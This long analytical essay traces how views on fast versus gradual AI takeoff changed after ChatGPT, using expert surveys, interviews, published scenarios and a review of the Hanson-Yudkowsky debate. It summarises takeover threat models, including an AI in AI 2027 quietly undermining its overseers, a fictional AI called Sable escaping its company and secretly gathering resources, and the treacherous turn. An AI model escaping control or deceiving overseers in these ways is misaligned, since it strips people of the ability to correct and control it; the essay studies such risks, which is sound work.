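AI Impacts surveyed a much wider group, researchers who publish at leading AI conferences, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, which were about fourteen months apart.

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* asked respondents how likely it was that an argument about an intelligence explosion was broadly correct, with five probability bands to choose from. The argument was that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, improvements in AI will accelerate technological progress, including further progress in AI, and that this feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster in less than five years.

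*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported that in 2016, 29 percent of respondents thought the argument was likely or quite likely to be correct, 21 percent thought the chances were about even, and 50 percent thought it unlikely or quite unlikely. In 2023 the figures were 29, 24 and 47 percent. Only 232 people answered the question in 2016 and 299 in 2023, so sampling error could hide a real change of seven or eight points.

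AI Impacts gave other respondents one of two related questions, both assuming that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) already existed. It defined HLMI as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Some respondents estimated the chance that technological progress would then speed up dramatically, for example tenfold. Their median answers were 20 percent within two years and 80 percent within thirty, in both 2016 and 2023. The others estimated the chance that machines would become vastly better than humans at all professions.

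| Median answer | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback argument is broadly correct | 41–60% | 41–60% | 41–60% |
| AI vastly better than humans within 2 years of HLMI | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| AI vastly better than humans within 30 years of HLMI | 50% | 60% | 60% |

In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace and her co-authors called these results "remarkably stable". The only change in the table, from 50 to 60 percent, happened before ChatGPT was released.

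In the same surveys, AI researchers came to expect human-level machine intelligence (HLMI) much sooner. In 2016 and 2022, the combined forecast gave it an even chance of arriving by about 2060. That date moved to 2047 in 2023 and to 2042 in December 2024, as Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reported. Researchers' views of what would happen after HLMI hardly changed. If chatbots had made them doubt an intelligence explosion, some of that doubt should have appeared in the surveys between 2022 and 2023.

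These questions measure belief in fast takeoff imperfectly. In the feedback argument, the loop can take almost five years and only "could" have this effect. Christiano could accept that, since he also expected AI to speed up AI research. The question about vastly better machines within two years is closer to the older scenario, because anyone who expects a takeoff lasting hours to months should give it a high probability. The median was 10 percent in every round, so most AI researchers never expected a fast takeoff, and there was no widespread belief for ChatGPT to reduce. The change this report examines happened mainly among the much smaller number of people who work on AI risk.

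Respondents may not have thought hard about the definitions, though. The blogger thezvi (2023), in *AI Impacts Survey*, objected that a machine that does everything better than a person, using a completely different architecture, is vastly better on the day it arrives, so a 10 percent chance of its being vastly better two years later makes no sense. If he is right, the stable answers may only show that different people made the same mistake each time. The answers about faster technological progress are more consistent, because the answer on the feedback argument, which had a five-year limit, fell between the medians for two years and thirty.

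AI Impacts drew a new sample for each round, and in 2023 it recruited from twice as many conferences as in 2022. Its surveys can therefore show that the distribution of opinion stayed about the same, but not whether individuals changed their minds in opposite directions. The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a panel of AI experts every month, and its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the eighth wave, from April and May 2026. This panel began too late to track how individuals' views changed after the release of ChatGPT.

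The surveys also include only people who chose to answer. In 2023, AI Impacts offered $50 to each researcher it reached, and 15 percent responded. The rate in 2024 was 10 percent. Researchers with more than 1,000 citations were less likely to take part in 2023, but their opinions about extremely bad outcomes were similar to everyone else's. An earlier survey by Müller and Bostrom had a 31 percent response rate. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) raises a more basic problem with it, which is that people who agree to predict when AGI will arrive have probably already decided that the subject is worth taking seriously.

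According to Portfolio, the 2024 round's organisers thought that researchers at the leading AI companies were probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts recruits from. This matters for takeoff because these researchers are best placed to see whether AI is speeding up AI research.

The 2024 answers also show that researchers can think an AI catastrophe is possible without it being their main concern. The median respondent put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of power, at 10 percent, up from 5 percent in 2023. But 83 percent were substantially or extremely concerned about AI spreading false information over the next thirty years, compared with 46 percent for powerful AI with badly set goals. In a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3 percent named existential risk as their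 main concern when they could answer in their own words.

### Interviews with researchers in 2024 and 2025

In interviews written up in April 2024, 17 AI safety experts described what they thought the first human-level AI would look like and how it might cause a catastrophe. The interviewer didn't ask everyone every question, so the counts below show how many people expressed a view, and the rest did not necessarily disagree.

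Seven of the 17 thought that the first human-level AI would be broadly similar to current LLMs, perhaps with changes to the training process and extra software to help it carry out plans. Four expected something quite different. Adam Gleave, for example, thought that developers would eventually run out of training data, and might then need a system that learned more efficiently.

Two of the seven said it was worth concentrating on LLMs regardless of how likely LLMs were to lead to human-level AI, because researchers can study current systems to learn how things might go wrong but can't study a kind of system that doesn't exist yet.

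Daniel Filan suspected that people were repeating a mistake. Not long before, many had expected the first general AI to look like AlphaGo because that was the breakthrough everyone was excited about. Now that language models were popular, everyone expected those to lead to general intelligence. He guessed that AGI would differ from LLMs about as much as LLMs differ from AlphaGo. Filan, who works in the field, was directly stating the salience explanation, though he applied it to expectations about the design of AI, not the speed of takeoff.

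Four of these experts thought a hard takeoff was likely, to varying degrees, and one thought it unlikely. Ajeya Cotra expected the transition to take between several months and a couple of years. David Krueger found it highly plausible that the world could go from mostly normal to superhuman AI running out of control in less than a month.

Krueger's main reason was that human researchers make very few decisions in a day, and much faster thinkers could improve AI designs far more thoroughly. He also mentioned routes that don't depend on self-improvement, such as governments abandoning safeguards during a crisis, or an AI quickly gaining access to more computing power or robots. The interviewer asked only two people whether one AI or many would end up in control, and both thought a single AI was more likely.

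The interviewer chose the seventeen people informally, and they are too few to estimate how common any of these views was. Four were in favour of the hard-takeoff view and one was against it, which doesn't show that most safety experts expected a hard takeoff. The interviews do show that some well-known researchers still took the fast scenario seriously a year and a half after ChatGPT.

Seven of the 17 accepted some version of a takeover by misaligned AI, and two argued against it. One of the two, Alex Turner, named an observation that had changed his mind. He had thought AI might behave like a literal-minded genie, so that asking for a simple program would require pages of instructions to rule out mistakes. In practice, a user can type a few words and an LLM usually does what they had in mind.

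Turner's observation is evidence about alignment, suggesting that some fears about AI misunderstanding its instructions were exaggerated, but it isn't evidence that takeoff will be gradual. He also called it a weird kind of plan for an AI to order proteins that assemble themselves into tiny factories, which is close to what Yudkowsky described in 2008. Finding that plan strange is an intuition, and living with helpful chatbots could easily strengthen it. Turner may therefore have been influenced by evidence on one part of the scenario and by the salience of chatbots on another.

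Gleave, by contrast, argued that takeover might not need superintelligence. He imagined a thousand cheap copies of an AI about as capable as he was, all working constantly, and thought the world was vulnerable enough for them to pose a serious threat. His argument is compatible with either a fast or a slow takeoff.

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews from August and September 2025 with 25 researchers from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and from universities including Berkeley, Princeton and Stanford. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

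Self-improvement was therefore a mainstream concern among the people interviewed, but they were talking about companies using AI to do their research, whereas Yudkowsky had imagined a program rewriting itself. Seventeen of the 25 expected companies or governments to increasingly keep their best coding and research systems for internal use. Many worried that this would concentrate power and let progress accelerate in secret. If they are right, a takeoff that is gradual for one company's staff could still surprise everyone else.

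Company researchers were less sceptical than academics about explosive growth. They may know more because they use unreleased systems every day, but they may also be influenced by working for companies that expect and need rapid progress. Academics make up much of the AI Impacts sample, so its stable answers could partly reflect who was easy to reach.

By autumn 2026, some researchers thought recursive self-improvement had already begun. The news site Cybernews surveyed 103 people who had published or contributed to AI papers, and Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reported the answers. About 26 percent said AI could already improve itself with little human involvement, and another 21 percent expected this within two years. Nearly two thirds found it very or somewhat plausible that such a system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years.

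Cybernews had no earlier round to compare this with, so nobody knows how much these beliefs had risen. It also ran the survey in October 2026, after weeks in which, Portfolio wrote with some exaggeration, hardly a day passed without an industry expert warning about AI. Such publicity could make self-improvement come to mind more easily, just as chatbots may once have made it come to mind less easily.

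### People who described changing their minds

A few people have publicly described changing their view of takeoff. One member of the effective altruism movement, which has supported a lot of work on AI risk, wrote that for years they had mostly believed in a fast takeoff, and therefore in a world with one dominant AI. They said they were now at least half persuaded of a slow takeoff with many AIs, and had much less idea what to do about it.

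The post linked to two sources in support of the new view and didn't mention chatbots. Most of it was about the consequences of that view. Under the old view, AI might end destructive competition between people, because one system would end up in charge. Under the new one, AI could become the biggest cause of that competition, since companies and countries would have strong reasons to cut corners on safety. So the writer now expected the technical problem to be easier and coordination to be harder.

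The writer's old belief had linked speed and the number of winners with the word "therefore", and both changed together. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who replied, suspected that the writer was also combining this new view with two others, that AGI would come from methods like today's and that it would come soon. He said that people often lump the three together, although they are different. Someone persuaded by evidence for one could easily adopt the others without noticing, and later remember changing their mind about all three for the same reason.

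Around 2021, thirteen years after the Hanson-Yudkowsky debate, a writer stated that machine-learning researchers had overturned Yudkowsky's picture of a single self-improving AI. A reader objected that many people still held Yudkowsky's view, and the writer agreed to soften the wording. The reader's impression was that gradual takeoff had gone from a minority to a majority position on LessWrong, though not an overwhelming one, mainly because of Christiano.

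This is one reader's impression, and the reader remembered only one informal collection of predictions that might support it. But if it is roughly right, the change happened before ChatGPT and came from an argument about economics and technology. The impression also shows how retelling could exaggerate the change, by turning a disagreement between two camps into a story in which one of them lost.

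The interviewer who spoke to the 17 safety experts in 2024 also reported coming away less worried about the classic takeover scenario and more worried about inequality and the collapse of institutions. When talking to friends about AI risk, the interviewer planned to stop emphasising recursive self-improvement and AIs with alien goals, and to say instead that AI would transform the world and that people should proceed with extreme caution.

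The interviews don't fully explain this. More of the experts had called a hard takeoff likely than unlikely, and takeover by misaligned AI was their most common story of how things would go wrong. Hearing many other stories had made those stories seem more important to the interviewer, who may also have found the simpler message easier to defend to friends. People who listened only to the interviewer afterwards would have heard much less about self-improvement than the experts had said.

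Christiano's view has also changed. In September 2026, Chivers reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that Christiano now saw "meaningful risk" of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". This claim is about how soon and how likely a catastrophe is, and it doesn't require a sudden jump. Readers who associate him with the reassuring side of the debate could mistake it for a return to the older scenario.

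## Takeover scenarios published after ChatGPT

Unlike surveys of researchers' beliefs, published scenarios show what writers thought was worth describing in detail. Those published after November 2022 include both kinds of takeover. Most of the best-known ones appeared between January and September 2025, so someone who started reading about AI risk that year would have encountered detailed versions of both at about the same time.

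### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) described the gradual scenario much more fully in *Gradual Disempowerment* than Christiano had in *What failure looks like*. They argued that people could permanently lose control of the future even if AI never makes a sudden jump and no AI systems work together to seize power. AI would only need to become a better and cheaper substitute for people in almost every role.

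Economies, cultures and governments serve human interests fairly well today, partly because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting or boycotting a company. Kulveit and colleagues think it matters more, though it is less visible, that these systems can't work without people. A company needs workers and customers, and a government needs taxpayers and soldiers, so both have reasons to keep people healthy, educated and willing to cooperate. If AI can replace people, those reasons weaken. It is hard to tell how much this would matter, because every society so far has depended on people.

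In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of GDP, and workers' share of GDP has stayed near 60 percent for over a century. People therefore do most of the work and decide, through what they buy, what the economy produces. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved to jobs the machines couldn't do. AI might compete with them for those jobs too. A company that insisted on human approval for every decision would be slower than its rivals and might go out of business. Students and employers would stop investing in skills they expected AI to take over, which would make replacing people even more attractive.

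People might end up living comfortably on investments or government payments while AI systems make more and more of the economic decisions. Alternatively, AI systems might outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to afford necessities in a rich economy. The early stages might not look alarming. In one simplified model in the paper, wages rise at first and then collapse before machines can do every task.

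Culture depends on people in a similar way. Ideologies that badly harm the communities that hold them tend to disappear when those communities lose out to others. If AI systems could write, select and spread ideas themselves, an ideology could survive even if it was hostile to all humans. An early and mostly harmless example is Sydney, the volatile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, and the posts entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in another company's model.

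Kulveit and colleagues compare a government that got most of its revenue from AI companies to states that live on oil revenue. These states don't need to tax their citizens much, so they have less reason to listen to them. Soldiers and police officers also limit what rulers can do because they can refuse orders, while automated forces might not. AI surveillance could let a government stop protests before they grew.

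People might hope to use one of these systems to repair another. For example, if AI took most jobs, a government could tax the AI companies and pay every citizen an income. Nobody would starve, but citizens would depend on a government that no longer needed them. The companies could also spend part of their profits on lobbying for lower taxes and on advertising to make AI more popular.

Kulveit and colleagues' argument is strongest on incentives, many of which already exist, and weaker on how far those incentives would lead. They explain how each step could happen but don't show that it is likely. Their conclusion requires institutions in competing countries to fail in the same direction until nobody can reverse it. It also assumes that AI will eventually outperform people at nearly everything, which is a strong claim even though it doesn't require AI to progress at any particular speed.

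"Gradual Disempowerment", published in January 2025, is poor evidence that specialists had abandoned the older scenario of abrupt takeover. It says that most discussions of AI risk were still about abrupt takeover or deliberate misuse. David Krueger, who co-wrote it, had told an interviewer that AI could plausibly run out of control in under a month. He may have written about gradual disempowerment because other people had neglected it.

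The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh published another gradual account in 2025. According to Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), she contrasts "decisive" risks, which arrive in one abrupt event, with risks that accumulate from many less severe harms. She groups these harms under the acronym MISTER, for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. Each harm makes society slightly less able to cope with the others.

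For example, a cyberattack might shut down the payment system for two weeks in a country where fake videos have made people distrust election results and automation has put many out of work. A healthier society would probably recover, but this one might not, because people wouldn't believe what the government told them about the attack and many would have no savings. In Kasirzadeh's account, institutions weaken until they collapse, whereas in *Gradual Disempowerment* they could appear to thrive, with low crime and rapid growth, even as they stopped serving people.

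### Whether people would resist

Petr Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objected in August 2026 that both accounts leave out most of what people would do in response. In his reading, they include feedback that makes the problem worse and almost none that would slow it down. The people in them lose their jobs, influence and privacy but remain "relatively static onlookers".

Jedlička thinks history makes this unlikely. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. Resistance to AI has already included hunger strikes, attempts to sabotage models by poisoning their training data, and a strike in which Hollywood writers demanded rules on the use of AI. Workers who now stand to lose their jobs are often highly skilled, and may be better at organising than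 weavers were. He imagines a conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose income depends on the industry, and "anti-AI radicals", who have lost out because of it.

He also expects countries to diverge. The European Union has stronger protections for workers than the United States, and the Chinese government has tighter control over how companies deploy AI. Disempowerment might therefore advance far in one country and hardly start in another, whereas Kulveit and colleagues describe it as global and permanent.

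Jedlička says only that they treat conflict peripherally. Their paper does discuss protest and revolution as people's last resort, but argues that a state with advanced AI could predict and prevent them. The disagreement is therefore partly about timing. Millions of people who lose their jobs may be able to force a change of course while police and soldiers are still human, but may not be able to if security forces are automated first.

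The historical examples are inconclusive. As Jedlička acknowledges, the direct effects of the machine-breaking were often short-lived, and Britain industrialised anyway. Governments would also hesitate to restrict AI if they expected rival countries to go ahead. But the Luddites lived in a country where most men could not vote, and a modern electorate has more ways to resist.

The possibility of resistance should lower the probability of a slow takeover more than that of a takeover lasting weeks, because a slow takeover gives people years to notice and object. But resistance could also start before a sudden takeover. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for an upheaval that begins because people expect superhuman AI, before anyone has built it. Fear of a sudden takeover could then lead governments to stop it. He doesn't estimate how likely this is, and he accepts that events could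 follow the gradual scenario for a long time before any revolt.

### AI 2027

*AI 2027*, published on 3 April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors, revived the scenario of a takeoff that lasts months. It is a detailed story about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that uses each generation of its AI to help build the next.

On the Lawfare podcast, Eli Lifland, another coauthor of *AI 2027*, explained an early step in the scenario, the "superhuman coder," an AI that programs as well as the best human but much faster and more cheaply. Lifland and his coauthors think such a system would considerably increase the productivity of AI research. On its own, though, it would speed up only the coding. For example, if writing and fixing code takes 60 percent of a project, and running experiments and deciding what to try next take the rest, then cutting coding time to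 zero would make the project two and a half times as fast. Going much faster would require an AI that could also choose better experiments, so that it needed fewer of them.

*AI 2027* moves from a superhuman coder to an AI researcher and then to superintelligence, with the milestones only months apart in 2027. According to a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, OpenBrain becomes a corporation of AIs, managed by fewer and fewer people, who understand less and less of what it does. A system called Agent-4 quietly undermines their oversight and prepares to shape its successor, Agent-5.

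A reader of the 2008 debate would recognize this story's speed, hostile AI and emphasis on self-improvement. But OpenBrain is a large company with a Chinese competitor close behind, and the two governments take a growing interest in the race. In the story, self-improvement is done by very many copies of an AI working as a research department, which takes so many chips that no one could do it alone on a computer in a basement.

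Many readers took the title of *AI 2027* as a forecast. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that the team had wanted the story to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed, and that adding detail always makes a story less likely to come true. The timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when the team started writing, but his median had moved later by the time they published. Nearly everyone on the team still considered 2027 one of the most likely years, or close to it.

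*AI 2027* is good evidence that serious forecasters again thought a takeoff lasting about a year was plausible, but much weaker evidence that they thought it would happen on the story's schedule. The year a forecaster considers most likely can still be improbable. For example, if a forecaster gives 2027 a 16 percent chance, 2028 a 14 percent chance, and every other year less than that, 2027 is the best single guess but has an 84 percent chance of being wrong.

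### Yudkowsky, Soares and the need for a fast takeoff

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares returned to the single-AI takeover in their September 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that developers grow modern AI through training rather than design it piece by piece, so nobody can choose its goals precisely. They conclude that a superintelligent system would probably end up with goals incompatible with human survival. In the book's illustrative story, an AI called Sable escapes from the company that built it and secretly gathers resources before becoming superintelligent.

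MIRI, where both men work, gave a shorter version of the case in *The Problem* (2025). It argues that AI won't stop at human level, and that superintelligent AI would very likely pursue its own goals, which would very likely be the wrong ones, so building it would be lethal. These steps include no estimate of how long the takeoff would last.

Clara Collier, who reviewed the book for the magazine *Asterisk*, thought that its argument nevertheless relied on a fast takeoff and didn't defend that assumption properly. Max Harms, a MIRI researcher, replied that the core argument works without one.

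The dispute is mainly about the claim that humanity has only one chance to get alignment right. Critics argue that a slow takeoff would let developers learn by trial and error. MIRI replies that systems too weak to take over have reason to behave well, so their good behaviour doesn't reveal what stronger systems would do, a problem known as the treacherous turn. On this view, even in a slow takeoff, developers must at some point deploy the first AI that could take over.

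This answer shows that a slow takeoff wouldn't remove the danger. But it could mean that the first AI able to win is only slightly different from one that researchers have studied for a year, which would give their methods a better chance of still working. Other AIs of similar strength might also help to watch it, unless they cooperated with it. In a takeoff lasting a week, researchers would have neither advantage. The argument for catastrophe therefore doesn't require a fast takeoff, but the book's near-certainty is harder to defend without one.

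### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan's *AI as Normal Technology* presents a view he developed with Sayash Kapoor in an April 2025 essay. It distinguishes the invention of a technology from the products people build with it, and both from its diffusion through society. A large language model is an invention and an AI code editor is a product. Diffusion requires people to learn to use the product and reorganise their work around it, which Narayanan and Kapoor expect to take decades, as it did with electricity. In a passage from the Berkman Klein Center's *AI Normal Technology* (2025), they object that both optimists and pessimists treat AI as "akin to a separate species".

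"AI as Normal Technology" draws its evidence largely from fields where mistakes can do serious harm. It cites a review of about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime, which found that most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. A widely used tool for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because each round of learning had to happen on real roads, where errors could kill people, whereas AlphaZero learned board games in hours by playing against itself.

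*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, which also published *AI 2027*, argued that Narayanan and Kapoor had looked only at the most cautious users, when the most aggressive would determine how fast AI spreads. Hospitals may be slow to buy AI systems, but one study found that 76 percent of doctors were already using ChatGPT to help with clinical decisions, mostly without any institution planning it. Narayanan and Kapoor had anticipated part of this reply, citing a finding that 40 percent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours.

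The AI Futures Project's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is more convincing about AI companies than about hospitals. The AI Futures Project argues that the companies face little regulation, are good at using AI, and adopt their own latest models immediately, so if AI can speed up AI research, its slow spread through the rest of the economy won't prevent an intelligence explosion inside them. Narayanan and Kapoor think risks and benefits come mainly from the use of AI in society, so fast progress inside a laboratory matters much less to them. The distinction between progress in a laboratory and use in society would be much less useful if a superintelligent AI could get around the usual barriers, for example by influencing officials.

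The two sides also disagree about how much AI can learn without slow real-world trials. The AI Futures Project points out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so driving itself doesn't take two decades to learn. AI took that long because it learns less from each example, and that could improve. The comparison is a little unfair, since a teenager has already spent sixteen years learning to see, move and predict what other people will do. But it shows that the slow learning of current systems isn't a fixed limit.

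Both sides predict continuous progress, but their views are otherwise far apart. Narayanan and Kapoor expect automation to play a gradually increasing role in AI development, without a single moment when recursive self-improvement begins. AI Futures Project replies that "there are no discontinuities in our model" either, only a curve that becomes very steep, and expects the self-improvement loop to begin within two to ten years.

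Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* describes a surge of interest in their essay after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. They supposed that some readers had changed their views a bit because the model disappointed them. They found this strange, because their thesis concerns how societies absorb technology over decades, and one disappointing product is hardly evidence for it.

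The table compares the main accounts on the four questions that make up a takeoff scenario.

| Account | Speed | Continuity | Leading actors | Role of self-improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kulveit and colleagues | Gradual, with no fixed timetable | Continuous | Many companies, states and AIs | Not needed |
| Kasirzadeh | Gradual, ending in collapse | Slow build-up, then a break | Many | Not needed |
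| Kokotajlo and colleagues | About a year | Continuous but very steep | One company with a close rival | Central |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Left open, though a faster takeoff strengthens the case | No jump strictly needed | One AI | Expected, but not essential |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Decades, without a takeover | Continuous | Many | Gradual automation of research |

Only Kokotajlo and his colleagues combine a fast takeoff with a central role for self-improvement, and even they dropped the idea of a sudden jump. The table covers only a few prominent works, so it can't show how common each view was.

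Academic classifications also began to treat the two kinds of takeover as separate risks. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) lists sudden and gradual loss of control among six catastrophic risks. Chin included sudden loss of control because leading AI companies typically test their models for it, and gradual loss of control because people increasingly regard it as credible. Companies can test a model for signs that it would resist its operators, but no test of a single model would reveal that a government had stopped needing its citizens. The sudden scenario therefore kept a place in the companies' safety procedures while the gradual one gained attention elsewhere.

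### The return of self-improvement

Self-improvement had become less central to the older scenario with the rise of deep learning, but it returned as part of AI companies' business plans. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that huge numbers of AI copies could do the work of AI researchers and compress years of progress into one year. Similarly, in a remark quoted by the AI Futures Project, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman suggested that the most significant thing about advanced AI might be that it allows people to do AI research faster.

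Later statements were more specific. According to The Decoder, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark estimated in May 2026 that there was a roughly 60 percent chance an AI would build its successor with no human involvement by the end of 2028. In September 2026 OpenAI confirmed in *Research acceleration* that it aimed to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The same month Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry".

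More than twenty researchers also published a paper on the subject in September 2026. They included Clark and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists who developed deep learning. The Brazilian magazine Exame reported that the paper cites tentative extrapolations in which AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. In 2008 an intelligence explosion had mainly concerned a few theorists outside the large laboratories, but by 2026 senior people at two competing companies were writing about it with some of the best-known academics in the field.

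Company leaders are well placed to know what their systems can do, but they also have reasons to exaggerate. Promising to automate research may attract investors and staff, and a target is partly a statement of intent. Hinton and Bengio don't run AI companies, so their agreement counts for more on this point.

Here a company runs thousands of agents that propose ideas, write code and test it on rented or purchased chips, whereas Yudkowsky described a program that rewrites itself. The result is usually a new model that must be trained, and each cycle could take weeks or months. Competitors and governments can see the data centres from outside, even if they can't see what the agents are doing.

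Automating AI research removes some of the old objections and strengthens others. Even if progress consists of many small innovations, as Hanson thought, a company with a hundred thousand automated researchers might produce a large share of them by itself. But it would still need chips, electricity and time for experiments, and its rivals could be automating their research too, so a fast takeoff could involve several companies.

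### How people argue about takeoff

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) studied how people defend their views on AI risk in conversation, using 491 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, a long-form interview show, from April 2018 to March 2026. Two language models separately summarised what each guest said about AI and broke the summary into conclusions and the premises behind them. A third model combined their answers. The study's themes included takeoff, jobs and human relationships.

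The study found 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 106 were pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral. Koçak and colleagues then compared the optimistic and pessimistic arguments to find where their premises conflicted. Two thirds of the conflicts were about forecasts or about what causes what. Statements about present or past facts made up about 39 percent of the premises but only 19 percent of the conflicts. The guests mostly agreed on the facts but drew different conclusions about the future.

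The AI researcher Yann LeCun thinks people can manage AI risks through gradual development, while the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks nobody can control superintelligence permanently. Both regard human extinction as unacceptable. They disagree partly because they have different views on whether AI will improve slowly enough for safety measures to keep up, and settling that question would resolve four of their other disagreements. They also disagree about whether people could recover from a failure.

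The study counted 21 optimistic and 35 pessimistic arguments about takeoff. Ten of the optimistic arguments were that there was no credible near-term path to superintelligence. Others were that chips and infrastructure would slow AI down, or that developers would add safeguards at each stage. Ten of the pessimistic arguments were about self-improving AI escaping human control, and most of the rest were that technology in general, or AI in particular, was advancing faster than people's ability to manage it.

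Optimists on the podcast therefore tended to find gradual progress reassuring, which Kulveit and colleagues argue it is not. Scenarios like theirs did come up, and in seven arguments elsewhere in the study, speakers claimed that AI would make humans obsolete or succeed them as the dominant species. But the most common pessimistic argument about existential risk, with 14 examples from 12 speakers, was that a misaligned superintelligence would eliminate humanity. These guests still worried about the older threat, though some of them may have imagined it arriving slowly.

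The study is limited as evidence about a change of opinion. One host chose all the guests, and people who accept a three-hour interview about AI may hold stronger views than most researchers. Two human reviewers accepted 196 of 200 extracted arguments without reservation, but they checked the arguments against summaries written by language models and could have missed errors in those summaries. Most importantly, the totals for takeoff combine eight years of interviews, so they can't show whether guests talked about sudden takeover less often after ChatGPT.

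A few famous works can be mistaken for a trend, so a yearly count of published writing on takeoff would be better evidence. *Gradual Disempowerment* and *AI 2027* appeared within three months of each other, and someone who read only the first could have formed the opposite impression of where the field was heading from someone who read only the second.

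## Old predictions scored against what happened

Surveys and published scenarios record what people believed about takeoff, but not whether they had good reason to change their minds. One way to check is to compare what the two sides predicted before large language models with what happened afterwards. This is difficult because they disagreed mainly about events that are still in the future, and most of their predictions about earlier years were made in passing.

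### The 2023 review of the Hanson-Yudkowsky debate

The most detailed attempt to score the old predictions is *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a LessWrong post from 2023. The reviewer went through about 700 pages of the debate, including the 2008 blog posts, a live debate in 2011 and follow-up essays up to 2013. The review covered only claims on which the following fifteen years had produced strong evidence. For each claim, the reviewer asked whether events would have been more surprising to someone who believed Hanson or to someone who believed Yudkowsky.

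Yudkowsky's predictions held up best on Cyc, a long-running project to build AI by entering facts about the world by hand. To record that Bob is an engineer, its staff link an entry for Bob to an entry for engineer, and a program reasons from millions of such links. Hanson thought this was promising and expected serious AI projects to import Cyc's knowledge. Yudkowsky proposed replacing every English word in an AI system with a random string and seeing what the system could still do. The chess computer Deep Blue would play just as well, but he thought the test would show that Cyc contained almost no knowledge of the real world. Language models have since learned far more from ordinary text than Cyc ever contained. Hanson had also predicted that AI able to use Cyc would arrive well before AI able to use random human writings, but the second kind came first.

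The reviewer also slightly favoured Yudkowsky for expecting AI to arrive before brain emulations, which Hanson had thought a little more likely to come first. Both had been very unsure about dates, so neither should have been greatly surprised.

Hanson did better on whether AI projects could learn from one another. In 2008 every project used a different design, and Yudkowsky thought this would prevent AI systems from exchanging what they had learned. He argued that even two AIs with the same design, if each learned about apples separately, would have thoughts "effectively written in a different language". He also expected improvements to stay inside the project that made them, which would help one project leave the others behind. Hanson replied that new technologies usually start in many styles and then converge, as cars did after early experiments with steam. Most leading AI systems now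 use the same type of neural network, the transformer, and improvements to it help with text, speech and images.

The reviewer called Hanson the clear winner on exchanging knowledge, but Christiano would have given that point to Yudkowsky. Christiano wrote that developers mostly train each new system from scratch and throw the old one away, which someone with Hanson's view should find very surprising. Another commenter thought two language models could share knowledge only if one trained on the other's output. Others pointed out that researchers can merge two networks by averaging their weights, but this usually works only if the networks shared the early part of their training.

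Training on another model's output may matter more for takeoff than merging networks. In 2023 hobbyists were already using text from GPT-4 to improve small models that anyone could download. If rivals can copy much of a leader's progress by training on its model's answers, a lead is hard to keep. But rivals can do this only while the leader sells access to the model, and many of the company and university researchers interviewed in 2025 expected companies to keep their best systems for themselves.

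It is also unclear whether improvements spread in the sense Yudkowsky meant, and one commenter suspected that the reviewer had misread him. Yudkowsky was describing an AI that edits its own mind, while the reviewer's evidence was that human engineers reuse one another's methods. Hanson was right about how the industry would develop under human researchers, but no AI had yet improved itself as Yudkowsky described, so that part of the claim remained untested.

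### Algorithms and computing power

The reviewer's most important point in Hanson's favour was about computing power. Yudkowsky thought better algorithms mattered much more than better hardware. He estimated that a roughly human-level mind could run on a 2008 desktop computer, and perhaps on a 1996 one. Hanson put more weight on hardware, and wrote that AI succeeds when computers become cheap enough to apply old methods "more vigorously".

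This disagreement affects both the speed of a takeoff and the number of leaders. If a weak AI needs only better algorithms to become superhuman, it could find them overnight on the computer it already has. If it needs a hundred times as many chips, it has to buy, rent or steal them, which takes time and is easier for others to notice.

People usually date the deep learning boom from AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network. Its developers trained it on graphics chips, which let them make it much larger than they otherwise could have. Over the next eight years, the computing power used to train leading systems doubled about every six months. The reviewer thought a believer in Yudkowsky's view would have found this extremely surprising.

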